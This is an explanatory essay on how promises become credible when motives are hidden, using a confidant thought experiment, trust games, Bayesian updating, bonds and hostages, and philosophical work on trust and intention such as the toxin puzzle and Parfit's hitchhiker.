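# Credible commitment and trust when motives are hidden

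## Trust, hidden motives and three kinds of agent

A credible commitment is a promise or threat that others have reason to believe its maker will carry out. A bank wants one from a borrower and a patient wants one from a surgeon, and both must decide whether to rely on someone whose motives they cannot see. Assurances help little, because a dishonest borrower would give the same ones. Game theorists and economists have worked out what can make such a promise believable, psychologists have tested whom people actually believe, and philosophers have argued over what trust is.

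People who bend their rules when enough is at stake seem less safe to deal with than people who never bend them. In *Inferring Trustworthiness From Moral Decision Making*, a short exchange between the psychologists Kahneman and Crockett, Kahneman said that if he judges acts by their consequences, "it means that you can't trust me", because in some circumstances he might decide to break a rule. But someone who holds several commitments and openly weighs them by a consistent method might earn as much trust as someone who keeps a single commitment whatever happens.

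### The confidant

Suppose a confidant promises to keep a friend's secret. In 10% of cases the secret reveals a serious danger to a third party, and the friend cannot tell beforehand whether hers does. She is the trustor, who decides whether to rely on the confidant, the trustee. He may be any of three kinds of agent.

An absolute agent never discloses what a friend confides. A weighing agent is committed both to his friend and to people in danger, and he settles conflicts between these commitments by a stated method that he applies consistently. He discloses only in the dangerous 10% of cases, and he tells his friend so before she confides anything. An opportunist, who may have introduced himself as either of the other two, discloses when somebody pays him and afterwards claims that there was a danger.

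| | Harmless secret, no payment on offer | Harmless secret, payment on offer | Secret reveals a danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute agent | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Weighing agent | Silent | Silent | Discloses, reports the danger |
| Opportunist | Silent | Discloses, claims a danger | Silent unless somebody pays |

Economists call the trustee's lasting motives, or his way of deciding, his type. He knows his type, but the trustor does not. She may also be unable to learn afterwards whether a danger existed, in which case she cannot tell an honest warning from a paid leak.

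Put numbers on her choice. She gains 1 if the confidant handles the secret as they agreed, loses 4 if he betrays it, and gets 0 if she confides nothing. Write p for the probability of proper handling. Confiding is then worth, on average,

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−4) = 5p − 4.

This is zero at p = 0.8 and positive above it, so she should confide if the probability of proper handling is at least 0.8. More generally, with a gain g from proper handling and a loss l from betrayal, the threshold is l / (g + l), which rises as the loss grows relative to the gain.

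If she knows that her confidant is an absolute agent, p is 1 and confiding is worth 1. If she knows that he is a weighing agent, the value depends on what they agreed. If she accepted his terms, disclosure in a dangerous case counts as proper handling, and confiding is again worth 1. If she regards every disclosure as a betrayal, p falls to 0.9 and the value to 0.5, so confiding is still better than keeping quiet. Keeping quiet would be better only if dangerous cases made up more than 20% of the total. A trustor who already knows that her secret is dangerous cannot use these averages, and if she wants silence whatever the consequences, the weighing agent is the wrong person to tell. The payoffs cover only the trustor's interests and leave out the harm to the third party that the absolute agent allows.

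### The trust game and hidden types

Economists study this situation in a simplified form called the trust game. *Trust versus Rationality*, by Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer, describes a version in which the first player receives $5 and can keep it or pass it to a partner. If she passes it on, it grows to $20, and the partner can send $10 back or keep everything.

The standard analysis starts from the last move. A partner who cares only about his own money prefers $20 to $10, so he keeps the $20. The first player foresees this and holds on to her $5. These two choices form an equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing only his or her own. Both players end up worse off than if trust had been honoured, which would have left each with $10. The partner would gladly promise to return the money, but once he has the $20, he has no reason to keep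 his promise.

*Trust, reciprocity, and social history* (Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe, 1995) introduced an earlier and more flexible version, the investment game. In an example from EconPort (2006), both players start with $10. If the first player sends all of it, the experimenter triples the amount, leaving the first player with $0 and the second with $40. The second player can then return any amount, and if he returns between $10 and $30, neither player ends up worse off than at the start. Berg and colleagues designed the game to exclude binding contracts, threats of punishment and reputation from repeated play. Without these, the theory predicts that selfish players will not trust each other, but more than half the participants in early studies by Dunning and colleagues handed over their money.

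The gloomy prediction assumes that the first player knows her partner to be selfish. Now hide his type. Let her believe with probability q that he is the sort who returns $10. Passing the money on then brings her 10q dollars on average against a certain $5, and if she cares only about the average she should trust when q is at least 0.5. In a game with hidden types an equilibrium has to specify beliefs as well as strategies, and players must revise those beliefs by Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies:

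P(type given evidence) = P(evidence given type) × P(type) / P(evidence).

In words, evidence raises the probability of a type to the extent that this type was likelier than the alternatives to produce it.

Back to the confidant. Suppose that the friend thinks him equally likely to be an absolute agent or an opportunist, and that a buyer turns up for half of all secrets. An absolute agent always keeps the secret and an opportunist keeps it half the time, so p = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. That is below 0.8, confiding is worth −0.25, and she says nothing. Then she learns that he kept an earlier secret for somebody else. The probability that he is an absolute agent rises to

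(1 × 0.5) / 0.75 = 2/3.

The probability that he will keep her own secret becomes 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0.5 = 5/6, or about 0.83. Confiding is now worth about 0.17, so a single observation has led her to confide in him when she would otherwise have refused. This calculation assumes that an opportunist takes every offer. If he held back to protect his reputation, a clean record would be weaker evidence. If she had instead learned that he had disclosed a secret, the probability that he is an absolute agent would have dropped to zero, because that type never discloses. A disclosure would not rule out a weighing agent, so a weighing agent's record is harder to interpret.

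People make a rough version of this inference all the time, and they use more than past conduct. Crockett observes that people can't see each other's motives directly, so they infer them from what others say and do, including which wrongs they condemn and whether they defend strict moral rules. If she is right, the absolute agent has an advantage even before he has kept any secrets.

### Reliance, trust and trustworthiness

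The 0.8 rule is met whenever p is high enough, whether the confidant keeps quiet out of loyalty, fear or forgetfulness. Some philosophers understand trust itself this way. On these "risk-assessment" views, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* explains, to trust someone is to rely on them because the risk looks low. Most philosophers think trust involves more than this. Reliance means planning on something happening, and one can rely on an alarm clock. Trust is an attitude towards a person that adds a further element to reliance, while trustworthiness is a property of the person one trusts. Philosophers disagree about what the further element is.

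Annette Baier argues in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) that trust differs from mere reliance because it depends on the other person's goodwill. As a first approximation, she defines trust as accepted vulnerability to another's "possible but not expected ill will". Trust exposes us to betrayal, whereas mere reliance exposes us only to disappointment. Kant's neighbours, for example, used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because they were relying on his routine and not on any goodwill towards them. Baier adds that when only the fear of penalties keeps a person in line, others rely on that person but no longer trust them. Critics reply that we trust strangers without presuming they have any goodwill towards us, and that a confidence trickster relies on his victim's goodwill without trusting the victim.

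Russell Hardin bases trust on self-interest rather than goodwill. In a passage from *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002) quoted by InterPARES Trust, a research project on records, he argues that I trust you because you value our continuing relationship and so have your own reasons to take my interests into account. You "encapsulate" my interests in yours. On this account, even an opportunist may behave well for years, as long as the friendship is worth more to him than any bribe. Such trust could fail if the bribe is large enough or the friendship is about to end, because he then loses his motive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample in which an employer treats the women on his staff decently only because he wants them near him for his sexual daydreams. He has an interest in continuing the relationship and behaves reliably, yet the women would not call him trustworthy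 if they knew his reason.

Katherine Hawley's account of trust leaves out motives. On her view, to trust someone to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to do it and to rely on them to meet it. Her example, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* retells, is a colleague who misjudges quantities and always brings too much lunch to work. I may rely on the leftovers, but he has made no commitment to provide them, so he does not betray me if he eats everything. If we have planned to eat together and I have told him how much I look forward to it, however, I can reasonably feel betrayed when he turns up without food.

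Hawley's and Baier's accounts differ on the confidant. On Hawley's account, an absolute agent and a weighing agent are equally trustworthy so long as each does what he undertook to do, because the weighing agent's undertaking included the exception. Baier's account is less favourable to the weighing agent. She thinks that trust reasonably weakens when the trustor suspects that the other person is willing to sacrifice her concerns to something else he cares about, and a weighing agent says openly that he is. But Baier doesn't admire rigid promise-keeping either. She imagines someone who keeps his promise to help her move house by leaving a suddenly sick mother to look after herself. She would accept no further promises from him, because he has shown bad judgement about when to keep one.

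A counterexample to Hawley supports the same conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the philosopher Andrew Kirton's case of an enlisted sailor struggling in the water after his ship had sunk. The rescuers had a commitment to save officers first, but the officers were fairly safe in lifeboats, and the sailor trusted the rescuers to ignore it. They followed it, and he nearly drowned and felt betrayed by them. If the case is convincing, people sometimes trust others to set a commitment aside.

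p is enough for the trustor's immediate decision. Motives matter to her because they indicate whether p will change when circumstances do. A confidant who keeps her secret out of affection may have the same record as one who keeps it because nobody has yet made him an offer. She would want to know which one she has before the secret becomes valuable to somebody.

### Trusted to do what?

Most philosophers treat trust as a three-place relation in which A trusts B to do X or, as Baier prefers, A trusts B with some valued thing C. The trust extends only to X or C. In Baier's example, a babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple has acted in an untrustworthy way, however kindly she meant it, because nobody entrusted her with the decoration.

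The two honest confidants differ in this third place. The friend trusts the absolute agent to perform one act, keeping silent. She trusts the weighing agent to follow a policy, a fixed mapping from circumstances to actions. Under this policy, he keeps silent unless someone is in serious danger, in which case he discloses. Any leak by the absolute agent is therefore a breach, while the weighing agent commits a breach if he leaks when there is no serious danger or stays silent when there is.

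A weighing agent who discloses in a dangerous case has not broken the rule he gave his friend, because the rule contained the exception. Kahneman wondered whether people are drawn to rule-based morality or to trustworthiness, and remarked that these do not seem to be the same thing. Hawley's account of trusting a person in general, rather than for a particular task, supports the distinction. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes her definition of such trust as "reliance on someone to fulfil whatever commitments she may have". Both honest confidants can satisfy that definition, unlike the opportunist.

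Trust requires competence as well as willingness, and following a policy does take more competence. Almost anyone can stay silent, but the weighing agent has to recognise a serious danger when he hears of one. Suppose that he means well but mistakes one harmless secret in twenty for a dangerous one. He then wrongly discloses secrets in 0.05 × 0.9, or 4.5%, of all cases. For a friend who accepted his terms, the probability of proper handling is 0.955, and confiding is worth about 0.78 instead of 1. Confiding still comfortably clears the threshold, but his method makes it less valuable even though he is honest.

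### Discretion and conditional policies

A confidant might also promise nothing more definite than to use his judgement. He has discretion: he decides each case afresh, and no earlier policy binds the choice. Baier takes this to be the usual position of a confidante, who has some say over when to share what she has heard "unless I swear her to absolute secrecy". The weighing agent falls outside both arrangements. He has sworn no absolute secrecy, but he fixed beforehand the circumstances in which he will speak, and he does not reopen the question when they arise. (Baier uses the word "discretion" more broadly, for any judgement about how to look after what one has been given, and in her sense the weighing agent keeps a little of it.)

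The distinction matters because many arguments against people who weigh are really arguments against discretion. One is about temptation. A confidant who decides each case afresh does so with the buyer's money in front of him, and almost any consideration can then seem a good reason to talk. The weighing agent's method gives the money no weight, so this argument applies to him only if he abandons the method. Another argument is that failure is hard to identify. Baier notes that the more discretion a trusted person has, the less clear it is when he has let anyone down. A promise to "speak only if a life is in danger" rules out nearly every disclosure, unlike a promise to "do what seems best", which rules out none.

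Disguise is a harder problem. Baier warns that people we trust with decisions, such as surgeons and plumbers, can act against our interests and then pass off the result as an honest use of the discretion we gave them. The opportunist's story about a danger is a disguise of this kind, and a stated policy does not prevent it. The friend knows from the policy which fact would justify a disclosure, but she may be unable to establish that fact. The story is useless against an absolute promise, because no danger would excuse the leak. This gives the absolute agent an advantage over the weighing agent that does not depend on confusing a policy with discretion.

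In practice, the weighing agent's advantage over plain discretion depends on how definite his method is. "Serious danger" needs interpreting, and nobody can list every circumstance in advance, as Shemmer (2025) points out in *The Difficult Choices of Trustworthy People*. A method that amounts to considering everything and doing the right thing is no different from discretion. But a person can have almost no discretion and still make exceptions, if he has specified them narrowly enough. Baier advises cutting the other person's discretion to practically nothing when fear is the only motive left in a relationship. A narrow conditional policy can come close to that without requiring silence while somebody is in danger.

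Even a precise policy has to govern what the confidant does later, when someone offers to buy the secret. He gives up nothing by announcing it, and an opportunist can announce the same policy just as easily. The opportunist can also say "I will never tell", so the absolute agent's promise, taken as words alone, is no more credible than the weighing agent's.

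## Making a promise credible by removing options or posting penalties

An opportunist's promise to keep a secret isn't credible, because he will still profit from selling the secret when a buyer turns up. He can make the promise credible by making the sale impossible or expensive before his friend decides whether to confide in him. Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) builds a theory of negotiation on such moves. Its central paradox is that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself".

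### Gaining by losing an option

Suppose a buyer is certain to turn up. The confidant values his friend's confidence at 1 and would make a further 3 by selling her secret. Her payoffs are the same as before. Each pair below lists her payoff first, then his.

```
Friend
 ├── says nothing .................  0, 0
 └── confides
      └── Confidant
           ├── keeps the secret ...  1, 1
           └── sells it ........... -4, 4
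```

Like the trust game, this tree can be solved from the last move. If she confided, he would sell, because he prefers 4 to 1, so she says nothing and both get 0. If selling is no longer an option, he can only stay silent, so confiding brings her 1 instead of 0. She confides, and he gets 1 as well. Giving up the highest payoff in the game leaves him better off, because she would never have confided in him while he could still get it.

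A person making a promise has to give up the option of breaking it before the other person decides whether to trust him, and she has to know that he has done so. Otherwise, as Schelling says, he has given up his flexibility for nothing.

Schelling also considered commitments that benefit one person at the other's expense instead of benefiting both. Suppose a buyer thinks a house is worth $20,000 but wants to pay only $16,000. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than that. The seller asks for $19,000. Without the bet, the buyer would accept and come out $1,000 ahead. With it, accepting would leave him $4,000 behind, so he refuses. A seller who prefers $16,000 to no sale has to accept that price.

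In both examples, someone binds himself in order to change what another person does. Elster (2003), in *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it*, separates this strategic precommitment from the non-strategic kind, which people use against their own later selves. On the traditional view he examines, precommitment is a decision made in a cool moment to prevent one in a heated moment. The standard case is Ulysses, who wanted to hear the Sirens without steering towards them. A confidant who sincerely intends to keep quiet but doubts his own resolve may need both kinds.

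### Destroying the option, delegating it or signing a contract

Ulysses had his men tie him to the mast so that he could feel the temptation but not act on it. Schelling gives more ordinary examples, such as time locks on bank vaults and trucks with signs announcing that the driver cannot control the locks. Two countries that want to keep an island out of military use may have to make it useless. But removing options is hard with a secret, because a confidant can't unlearn it. The friend sharing the secret could leave him a sealed letter in a time-locked box, but then he couldn't advise her or warn anyone.

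A trustee could instead hand the decision to somebody else. Schelling's house buyer might be an agent whose board has authorised him to pay $16,000 and will not meet again for months. Ulysses delegated to his crew when he told them to ignore any orders he gave within earshot of the Sirens. Fessler and Quintelier point out in *Suicide Bombers, Weddings, and Prison Tattoos* that anyone who helps to enforce another person's commitment takes on some burden, so the delegate needs a reason to do it. Ulysses' crew already owed him obedience. In a rotating savings club, where members pay into a pool and take turns to collect it, each member makes sure the others pay because her own payout depends on it. Without such a reason, the trustor will doubt the delegate instead of the trustee.

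An enforceable contract lets a court enforce the promise. Schelling remarks that textbooks list the "right" to be sued among the privileges of a corporation. A company that nobody could sue would struggle to borrow money, because lenders would have little reason to trust its promise to repay. Stone and Stremitzer (2020), in *Promises, Reliance, and Psychological Lock-In*, found in experiments that people were more likely to keep a promise the more the other person had relied on it. The recipients anticipated this and invested too much in order to lock the promisor in. Legal enforcement can reduce this overinvestment, because the recipient no longer has to use her own exposure to put pressure on the promisor.

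### How large a penalty must be

A bond leaves the option open but puts a price on it. Let g be the trustee's gain from breaking his promise, d the chance that somebody detects the breach, B the bond he would then forfeit, and F the value of the future dealings he would expect to lose. The bond is large enough if

g ≤ d × B + F.

The confidant gains 3 by selling. If his friend has an even chance of finding out and he expects no further dealings with her, the bond B must satisfy 3 ≤ 0.5 × B, so it must be at least 6. At exactly 6 he is indifferent, so a cautious friend would ask for slightly more. If he would also lose a friendship worth 1 by breaking his promise, a bond of 4 is enough. If she would find out only one time in ten and he has no friendship to lose, he has to post 30, which may be more than he owns.

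Bonds can be expensive even for people who mean to keep their word. Abramowicz and Ayers (2010), in *Compensating Commitments*, imagine someone who wants to lose thirty pounds in a year and has a 10% chance of managing it. Putting $10,000 at stake raises the chance to 40%, but the expected forfeit is 0.6 × $10,000, or $6,000. They propose that the dieter sell the right to any forfeited money to a third party, who should be willing to pay nearly $6,000 for it. The dieter keeps that payment whatever happens, so failing still costs $10,000. They suggest that governments could back promises of balanced budgets or low inflation in the same way. The drawback is that the buyer profits if the promise fails.

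### Hostages in theory and in experiments

Game theorists often call such a bond a hostage. Schelling, in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, recalls that ancient enemies exchanged real ones and married their sons and daughters to each other. In the simple model that the sociologist Raub (2009), in *Commitments by Hostage Posting*, describes, the trustee first decides whether to post something he values. The trustor sees his choice, and then the two play a trust game. He loses the hostage only if she trusts him and he abuses her trust. Write T for his payoff from abusing trust, R for his payoff from honouring it, and K for the value of the hostage to him. There is an equilibrium in which he posts the hostage, she trusts him and he honours her trust if

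K > T − R.

For the confidant, T − R = 4 − 1 = 3. This is the same penalty condition as before, with certain detection and no future dealings.

The simple model implausibly implies that the trustee would willingly post a hostage of any size. Raub (2004), in *Hostage Posting as a Mechanism of Trust*, developed a richer version in which the trustor can't tell a reliable trustee, who has no opportunity to abuse trust, from an unreliable one, who does. Posting a hostage also has costs, which may differ between the two types, and a trustee can lose his hostage through bad luck even after behaving well.

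In this version, a hostage can bind the trustee, compensate the trustor or signal the trustee's type. Raub's main example is an employer who pays to train someone who may then leave. If the employee agrees to repay the training costs when he quits early, the agreement binds him and compensates the employer. If he instead buys a house near the office, the employer gets nothing when he leaves. But buying the house weakens his bargaining position with other employers, which hurts him only if he has or expects an outside offer. His willingness to buy it is therefore evidence that he doesn't expect one.

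A similar calculation works for the confidant. Suppose detection is certain and the bond is slightly more than 3. Arranging it costs a reliable confidant 0.5 and an opportunist 1.5. The reliable one gains 1 from his friend's confidence, so he nets 0.5. The opportunist would lose at least 0.5 whether he kept the secret or sold it, so he doesn't post the bond, and the friend can trust anyone who does.

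The risk of accidental forfeiture limits how large the hostage can be. If an honest confidant would forfeit a bond of 6 by accident in one case out of five, he loses 1.2 on average. That is more than the 1 he gains from being trusted, so he would do better to refuse to post the bond.

Raub reports that, in laboratory experiments on trust games and related dilemmas, hostages that compensated the trustor had a strong effect on trust and cooperation. The simple model doesn't predict that compensation should matter, since a trustor who is sure that the hostage will keep the trustee from abusing trust expects no loss. Perhaps it mattered because participants weren't sure of this.

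When either side can cheat, both may need to post a hostage. In *Resolving social conflicts through hostage posting*, Keren and Raub (1993) worked out when this leads to cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating but both do better if neither cheats. The hostage need not be money. Schelling imagined a kidnapper who wants to free his prisoner but fears that the prisoner will inform on him. The prisoner could confess to a crime of his own, or commit one in front of the kidnapper, so that each could incriminate the other.

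Gambetta and Przepiorka (2019), in *Sharing Compromising Information as a Cooperative Strategy*, tested this idea on 186 students in Bologna. Two players could stay out of a joint venture and earn €4.50 each, or trust each other. If both trusted, a coin toss decided who controlled the proceeds. That player could share, giving each €6.50, or cheat, taking €8.50 and leaving the partner with a loss of €1. After eight rounds, the experimenters labelled the 94 students who had chosen to cheat at least three times "hawks" and the others "doves". In some later rounds, a player could pay €0.50 to impose a €4 penalty on a partner whose hawk label had been revealed.

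Cheating brought an extra €2, so the penalty was large enough to offset this gain if the partner would impose it at least half the time. When two hawks both chose to reveal their labels, they cooperated about as often as pairs of doves. When the experimenters revealed the labels automatically, the penalty still increased cooperation between hawks, but not to the doves' level. Most hawks kept their label hidden when they had the choice, and they revealed it even less often once doing so exposed them to a penalty. The few who revealed it may have been unusually willing to cooperate or unusually quick to understand the game, so the penalty may not explain all of their cooperation.

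### Why motives matter less

A friend who thinks her confidant is as likely to be an opportunist as an absolute agent has reason to say nothing. But if he posts a bond of slightly more than 6 and no buyer offers more than 3, even an opportunist keeps her secret. The probability of proper handling rises to 1, so she can confide in him. The main strength of removing options or posting penalties is that she can do this without learning anything about which type he is.

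Fessler and Quintelier distinguish subjective commitment, in which someone sticks to a course because he values it in itself, from objective commitment, in which his own earlier actions have made leaving it costly. Their starkest example is a would-be suicide bomber who has recorded a video announcing his plan. If he backs out, he and his family face ostracism, whatever he now thinks of the cause. They argue that signals based on objective commitment are more reliable. (Whether someone can bind himself by intention alone is a separate question.)

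The friend still has to estimate the highest price a buyer might pay and how much the confidant would mind losing the bond. If a buyer offers him 10, a bond of 6 with even odds of detection will not stop him, and he would need to post 20. A confidant who cares little about money may need an even larger bond. She can skip these estimates only if he has given up the option altogether.

### Where the devices fail

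A penalty makes a promise credible only if others can tell whether the promise was broken. Schelling lists promises that nobody can check, such as a bribed voter's promise in a secret ballot or a teacher's promise to keep his politics out of the classroom. The parties can tie the payment to something visible instead, such as the candidate winning, but then the voter's reward depends mostly on what other people do. In 1950 the agency that ran the Marshall Plan announced that it would give more aid to countries with sound policies and less to the others. Because it had not fixed the amounts they would otherwise have received, nobody could have told whether it had carried out the threat, so the threat was not very plausible.

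Even when everyone can see the breach, the parties may prefer to waive the penalty. Suppose the confidant's bond would go to a charity and his friend would have to pay a lawyer to enforce it. After a leak, enforcement would cost her money without undoing the damage. He would pay up to 6 to avoid enforcement. If he expects to settle for 2, the expected penalty is 0.5 × 2, or 1, and selling the secret for 3 is worthwhile after all. She would be more willing to enforce the bond if the money came to her, but she would also have a reason to allege leaks that never happened.

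The house buyer's bet has the same weakness. The seller can offer the third party a small sum to release the buyer from the bet, and threaten to sell for $16,000 if he refuses. At that price the third party collects nothing, so he should accept. Schelling suggests betting with many people, because it would cost too much to bring them all into the negotiation. He also imagines firms that would hold such contracts and depend on a reputation for never renegotiating.

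Irreversible commitments have their own danger. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. Suppose a driver scores 1 for going straight while the other swerves, −1 for swerving while the other goes straight, 0 if both swerve and −10 if they crash. A driver who visibly throws away her steering wheel leaves the other a choice between −1 and −10, so he swerves. But if both throw away their wheels at once, they crash, although each one's move would have won against an uncommitted opponent.

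Suppose a driver must decide whether to commit to going straight before she can see what the other driver has done, and that two uncommitted drivers would both swerve. If q is the chance that he has committed, committing brings her (1 − q) − 10q on average and staying free brings her −q, so committing is better only if q is below 0.1. Schelling describes the same problem in a society where oaths are absolutely binding and people bargain by post. A buyer and seller swear to incompatible prices before either receives the other's letter, and they lose a sale both wanted. A driver could reserve the right to swerve if the other driver had no steering wheel, but the other driver could then win by throwing his away.

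### Penalties on warranted exceptions

Commitment also makes it harder to respond to events. *New Journal Article on the Value of Commitment*, from the Swiss technical university EPFL, illustrates this with a three-day game by Weber, a researcher there. On the first day a teacher announces what he will do on the third, and on the second day a student shows him some work. The more firmly the teacher has committed himself, the less his final action can depend on the quality of the work.

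The weighing agent has this problem if he forfeits his bond whenever he discloses a secret. He speaks in the dangerous 10% of cases and reports each disclosure, so he forfeits the bond every time. With a bond of 6, he loses an average of 0.6 (0.1 × 6) out of the 1 he gains from his friend's confidence. An opportunist who sells a secret has an even chance of escaping the penalty, so he expects to lose only 3 per sale, while the weighing agent loses 6 per warning because he reports himself.

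The bond may also stop him from giving the warning. If preventing the harm is worth 4 to him, he will stay silent rather than forfeit 6, exactly as an absolute agent would. If more than a sixth of the secrets were dangerous, the bond would cost him more than the friendship was worth, and he would refuse to post it. His friend might then take him for an opportunist, since opportunists also refuse.

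The bond could include an exception so that he forfeits nothing if there was a real danger, but an opportunist could exploit it by inventing a danger. Schelling makes a related point about threats, which he holds are most credible when they leave as little room as possible for judgement, because the other side will notice any loophole.

How much this matters depends on who judges the claim. Suppose a tribunal believes half of all invented dangers and wrongly rejects one genuine danger in five. An opportunist who sells now forfeits the bond with probability 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, so the bond has to double to 12 to deter him. The weighing agent is still better off with the larger bond and the exception, because his average loss falls from 0.6 to 0.1 × 0.2 × 12, or 0.24, and the expected cost of giving a warning falls from 6 to 2.4. The exception doesn't help if the tribunal can't tell real dangers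 from invented ones at all, because it either believes everyone, and no bond deters the opportunist, or believes nobody, and every warning forfeits the full bond.

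## Binding oneself by intention, and showing it to others

If a confidant forfeits a bond whenever he reveals a secret, the bond can stop an opportunist from selling it, but it can also stop someone who weighs the consequences from giving a warning. A confidant who could bind himself by intention alone would avoid that problem. He could resolve to keep quiet unless somebody was in danger, and he would forfeit nothing by speaking then. But he would have to keep his resolution when a buyer made an offer, and his friend would need some way to tell that he had made the resolution.

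### The toxin puzzle

In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) imagined a billionaire who shows a woman a vial of toxin that would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay her $1 million tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A brain scanner that she knows to be accurate will check her intention. She doesn't have to drink the toxin to keep the money, and she may change her mind once she has it.

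Her difficulty arises in four steps:

1. The money depends on what she intends at midnight, not on what she later drinks.
2. By the afternoon she either has the money or doesn't, so drinking can only make her ill.
3. She knows this at midnight, so she expects not to drink.
4. She can't intend to do something that she expects not to do.

The woman offered $1 million in Kavka's story would happily suffer a day's illness for the money, yet she can't collect it. Her son, a Pentagon strategist, suggests she sign a contract to give everything she owns to her least favourite political party if she doesn't drink the toxin. But the billionaire's terms exclude such outside incentives, along with hypnosis and deliberate forgetting.

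Kavka concludes that people can't form an intention at will, because it depends on their reasons for the act, much as a belief depends on evidence. He allows that intending to drink would be easier for someone who took pride in never releasing herself from a promise to herself, since she would have a reason to drink. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) adds that a superstitious person might also manage it if she feared that taking the money without drinking the toxin would bring a jinx. For everyone else, according to *So why can’t you intend to drink the toxin?*, philosophers widely agree that merely deciding to drink won't produce the intention. The most prominent dissenters are David Gauthier and Edward McClennen.

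The puzzle remains even if the scanner is imperfect. Wapner (2024) replaces it with a lie detector and puts the accuracy of current ones at 70% to 80%, both for passing true statements and for catching false ones. At 80%, a false claim that she intended to drink would pass one time in five and earn her $200,000 on average. A sincere intention would earn her $800,000 on average, so she would still have a strong reason to want one.

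### Parfit's hitchhiker

In a case from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), a person rather than a scanner judges someone's intention. A traveller's car has broken down in the desert, and the only driver nearby will take her home for a reward, say $1,000. She has no money with her, so she can only promise to pay when they arrive. Both care only about their own interests, and she can't lie convincingly. She will gain nothing by paying once she is home, so she knows she won't pay. The driver can see this in her face and leaves her there.

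The confidant with a buyer waiting is in the same position if his friend can read his mind. She sees that he would sell her secret, so she tells him nothing. Being able to show his intentions doesn't help him if he can't form the intention to keep her secret.

Paying the driver looks more sensible than drinking the toxin, partly because the driver has done something to earn the money. But a traveller who cares only about her own interests can't act on that reason. She needs either a self-interested reason to pay or a way of reasoning that doesn't have her decide afresh once she is home.

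### Gauthier: choosing a disposition

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier argues that a person should already be a constrained maximiser when she makes an agreement. A straightforward maximiser does whatever serves her interests best at each moment, while a constrained maximiser keeps agreements with people disposed to do the same, even when breaking them would benefit her more. As MacIntosh explains in *Two Gauthiers?*, Gauthier holds that it is rational to become a constrained maximiser because this disposition brings the highest utility one can practically attain in dealings with such people. Gauthier also argues that it is rational to act on the disposition once one has it.

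Critics deny that an act is rational just because it was rational to become disposed to do it. Parfit imagined a robber who threatens to shoot the children of a man called Moe unless Moe opens his safe. Moe takes a drug that makes him briefly irrational, and he reels about the room inviting the robber to go ahead. The robber can no longer influence him and so has no reason to stay. It was rational for Moe to take the drug, even though what he says under its influence is irrational. Similarly, it might be rational to become someone who pays drivers but still irrational to pay one.

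Gauthier revised his argument in 1994, and MacIntosh (2022) lists its steps. The aim of rational choice is to make one's life go as well as possible, and the right way to deliberate is whichever way achieves this. A person can rationally intend an act only if she can expect that doing it will be rational. And she can't rationally carry out an intention if she expects that doing so will leave her worse off than if she had never formed it.

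The traveller passes this last test, because she is better off alive and $1,000 poorer than stranded in the desert. So does the toxin drinker, who has a million dollars and a day's illness instead of neither. A confidant who keeps the secret also passes, because he gets 1 instead of the 0 he would have got had he never resolved to keep it. But suppose a shopkeeper threatens to burn down his own shop unless his landlord lowers the rent. If the landlord refuses, burning the shop leaves the shopkeeper worse off than if he had never made the threat, so it fails the test. Gauthier's test therefore supports many promises without supporting every threat. It doesn't fully answer Parfit, who could say that a way of deliberating can be beneficial even if some of the acts it recommends are irrational.

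The driver may not care who wins this argument, since he only needs to know whether she will pay. It matters more to the traveller, because if she comes to believe on the way home that paying is irrational, she may talk herself out of paying.

### McClennen: carrying out the best plan

McClennen reaches a similar conclusion through resolute choice. A resolute chooser compares whole plans in advance, adopts the best one she can actually carry out, and later acts on it because she adopted it. In the toxin case, she can't choose to intend to drink and then not drink, because nobody can form that intention while planning to drop it. She can either intend to drink and then do so, which brings $1 million and a day's illness, or do neither. The first plan is better, and she would agree both at midnight and the next afternoon that she was right to choose it.

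Holton (2009), in *Strength of Will*, describes two common principles about planning, one of which this kind of view gives up. The first is that people shouldn't form an intention they already think they should revise when the time comes to act. The second is that their plans should depend on how they will rank their options at that time. Anyone who accepts both will plan around future temptations but never plan to resist them. A person with what Holton calls "strong resolution" keeps the first principle and drops the second, so she follows the ranking she had when she made the resolution.

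Holton worries that this leaves the drinker too little to do when the time comes, so that she resembles a machine locked into a plan. By then the million dollars is secure whether or not she drinks the toxin, and drinking it would only make her ill. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that many people find the idea of drinking it completely counterintuitive, and that they count it against Gauthier's and McClennen's theories that they recommend doing so.

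### Bratman: when a plan loses its hold

Michael Bratman agrees that plans should have some power over later choices, but he gives them less power. Bratman (1999), in *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention*, starts from the idea that people plan because they have too little time and attention to think everything through from scratch, and because they can't coordinate their activities unless they can predict what they will do.

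*Personal Rules and Rational Willpower* (Bratman, 2005) describes someone who likes wine with dinner but wants to work afterwards, so she adopts a policy of drinking one glass. During dinner, she briefly values a second glass more than keeping to the policy. Her policy has a presumption in its favour, but a present preference would normally override it, since following a policy regardless would be what Bratman calls "policy worship". This preference doesn't override it because she knows she would later regret drinking the second glass and would be glad if she had refused it.

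The toxin case has the opposite pattern. The person offered the money expects to regret drinking and not to regret leaving the vial alone, so the plan gives her no reason to drink and she can't form the intention. Bratman's condition also seems to leave Parfit's traveller stranded in the desert, because a purely selfish person would be glad afterwards that she kept the $1,000.

The condition separates two kinds of confidant who might otherwise look alike. One would be ashamed the next morning if he sold the secret, so the buyer's money is a temptation to him, like the second glass, and he can rationally resolve to refuse it. The other kind would not regret the sale, and his resolution fails for the same reason as an intention to drink the toxin. A friend who relies on a confidant's resolution therefore has to judge how he would feel after a betrayal.

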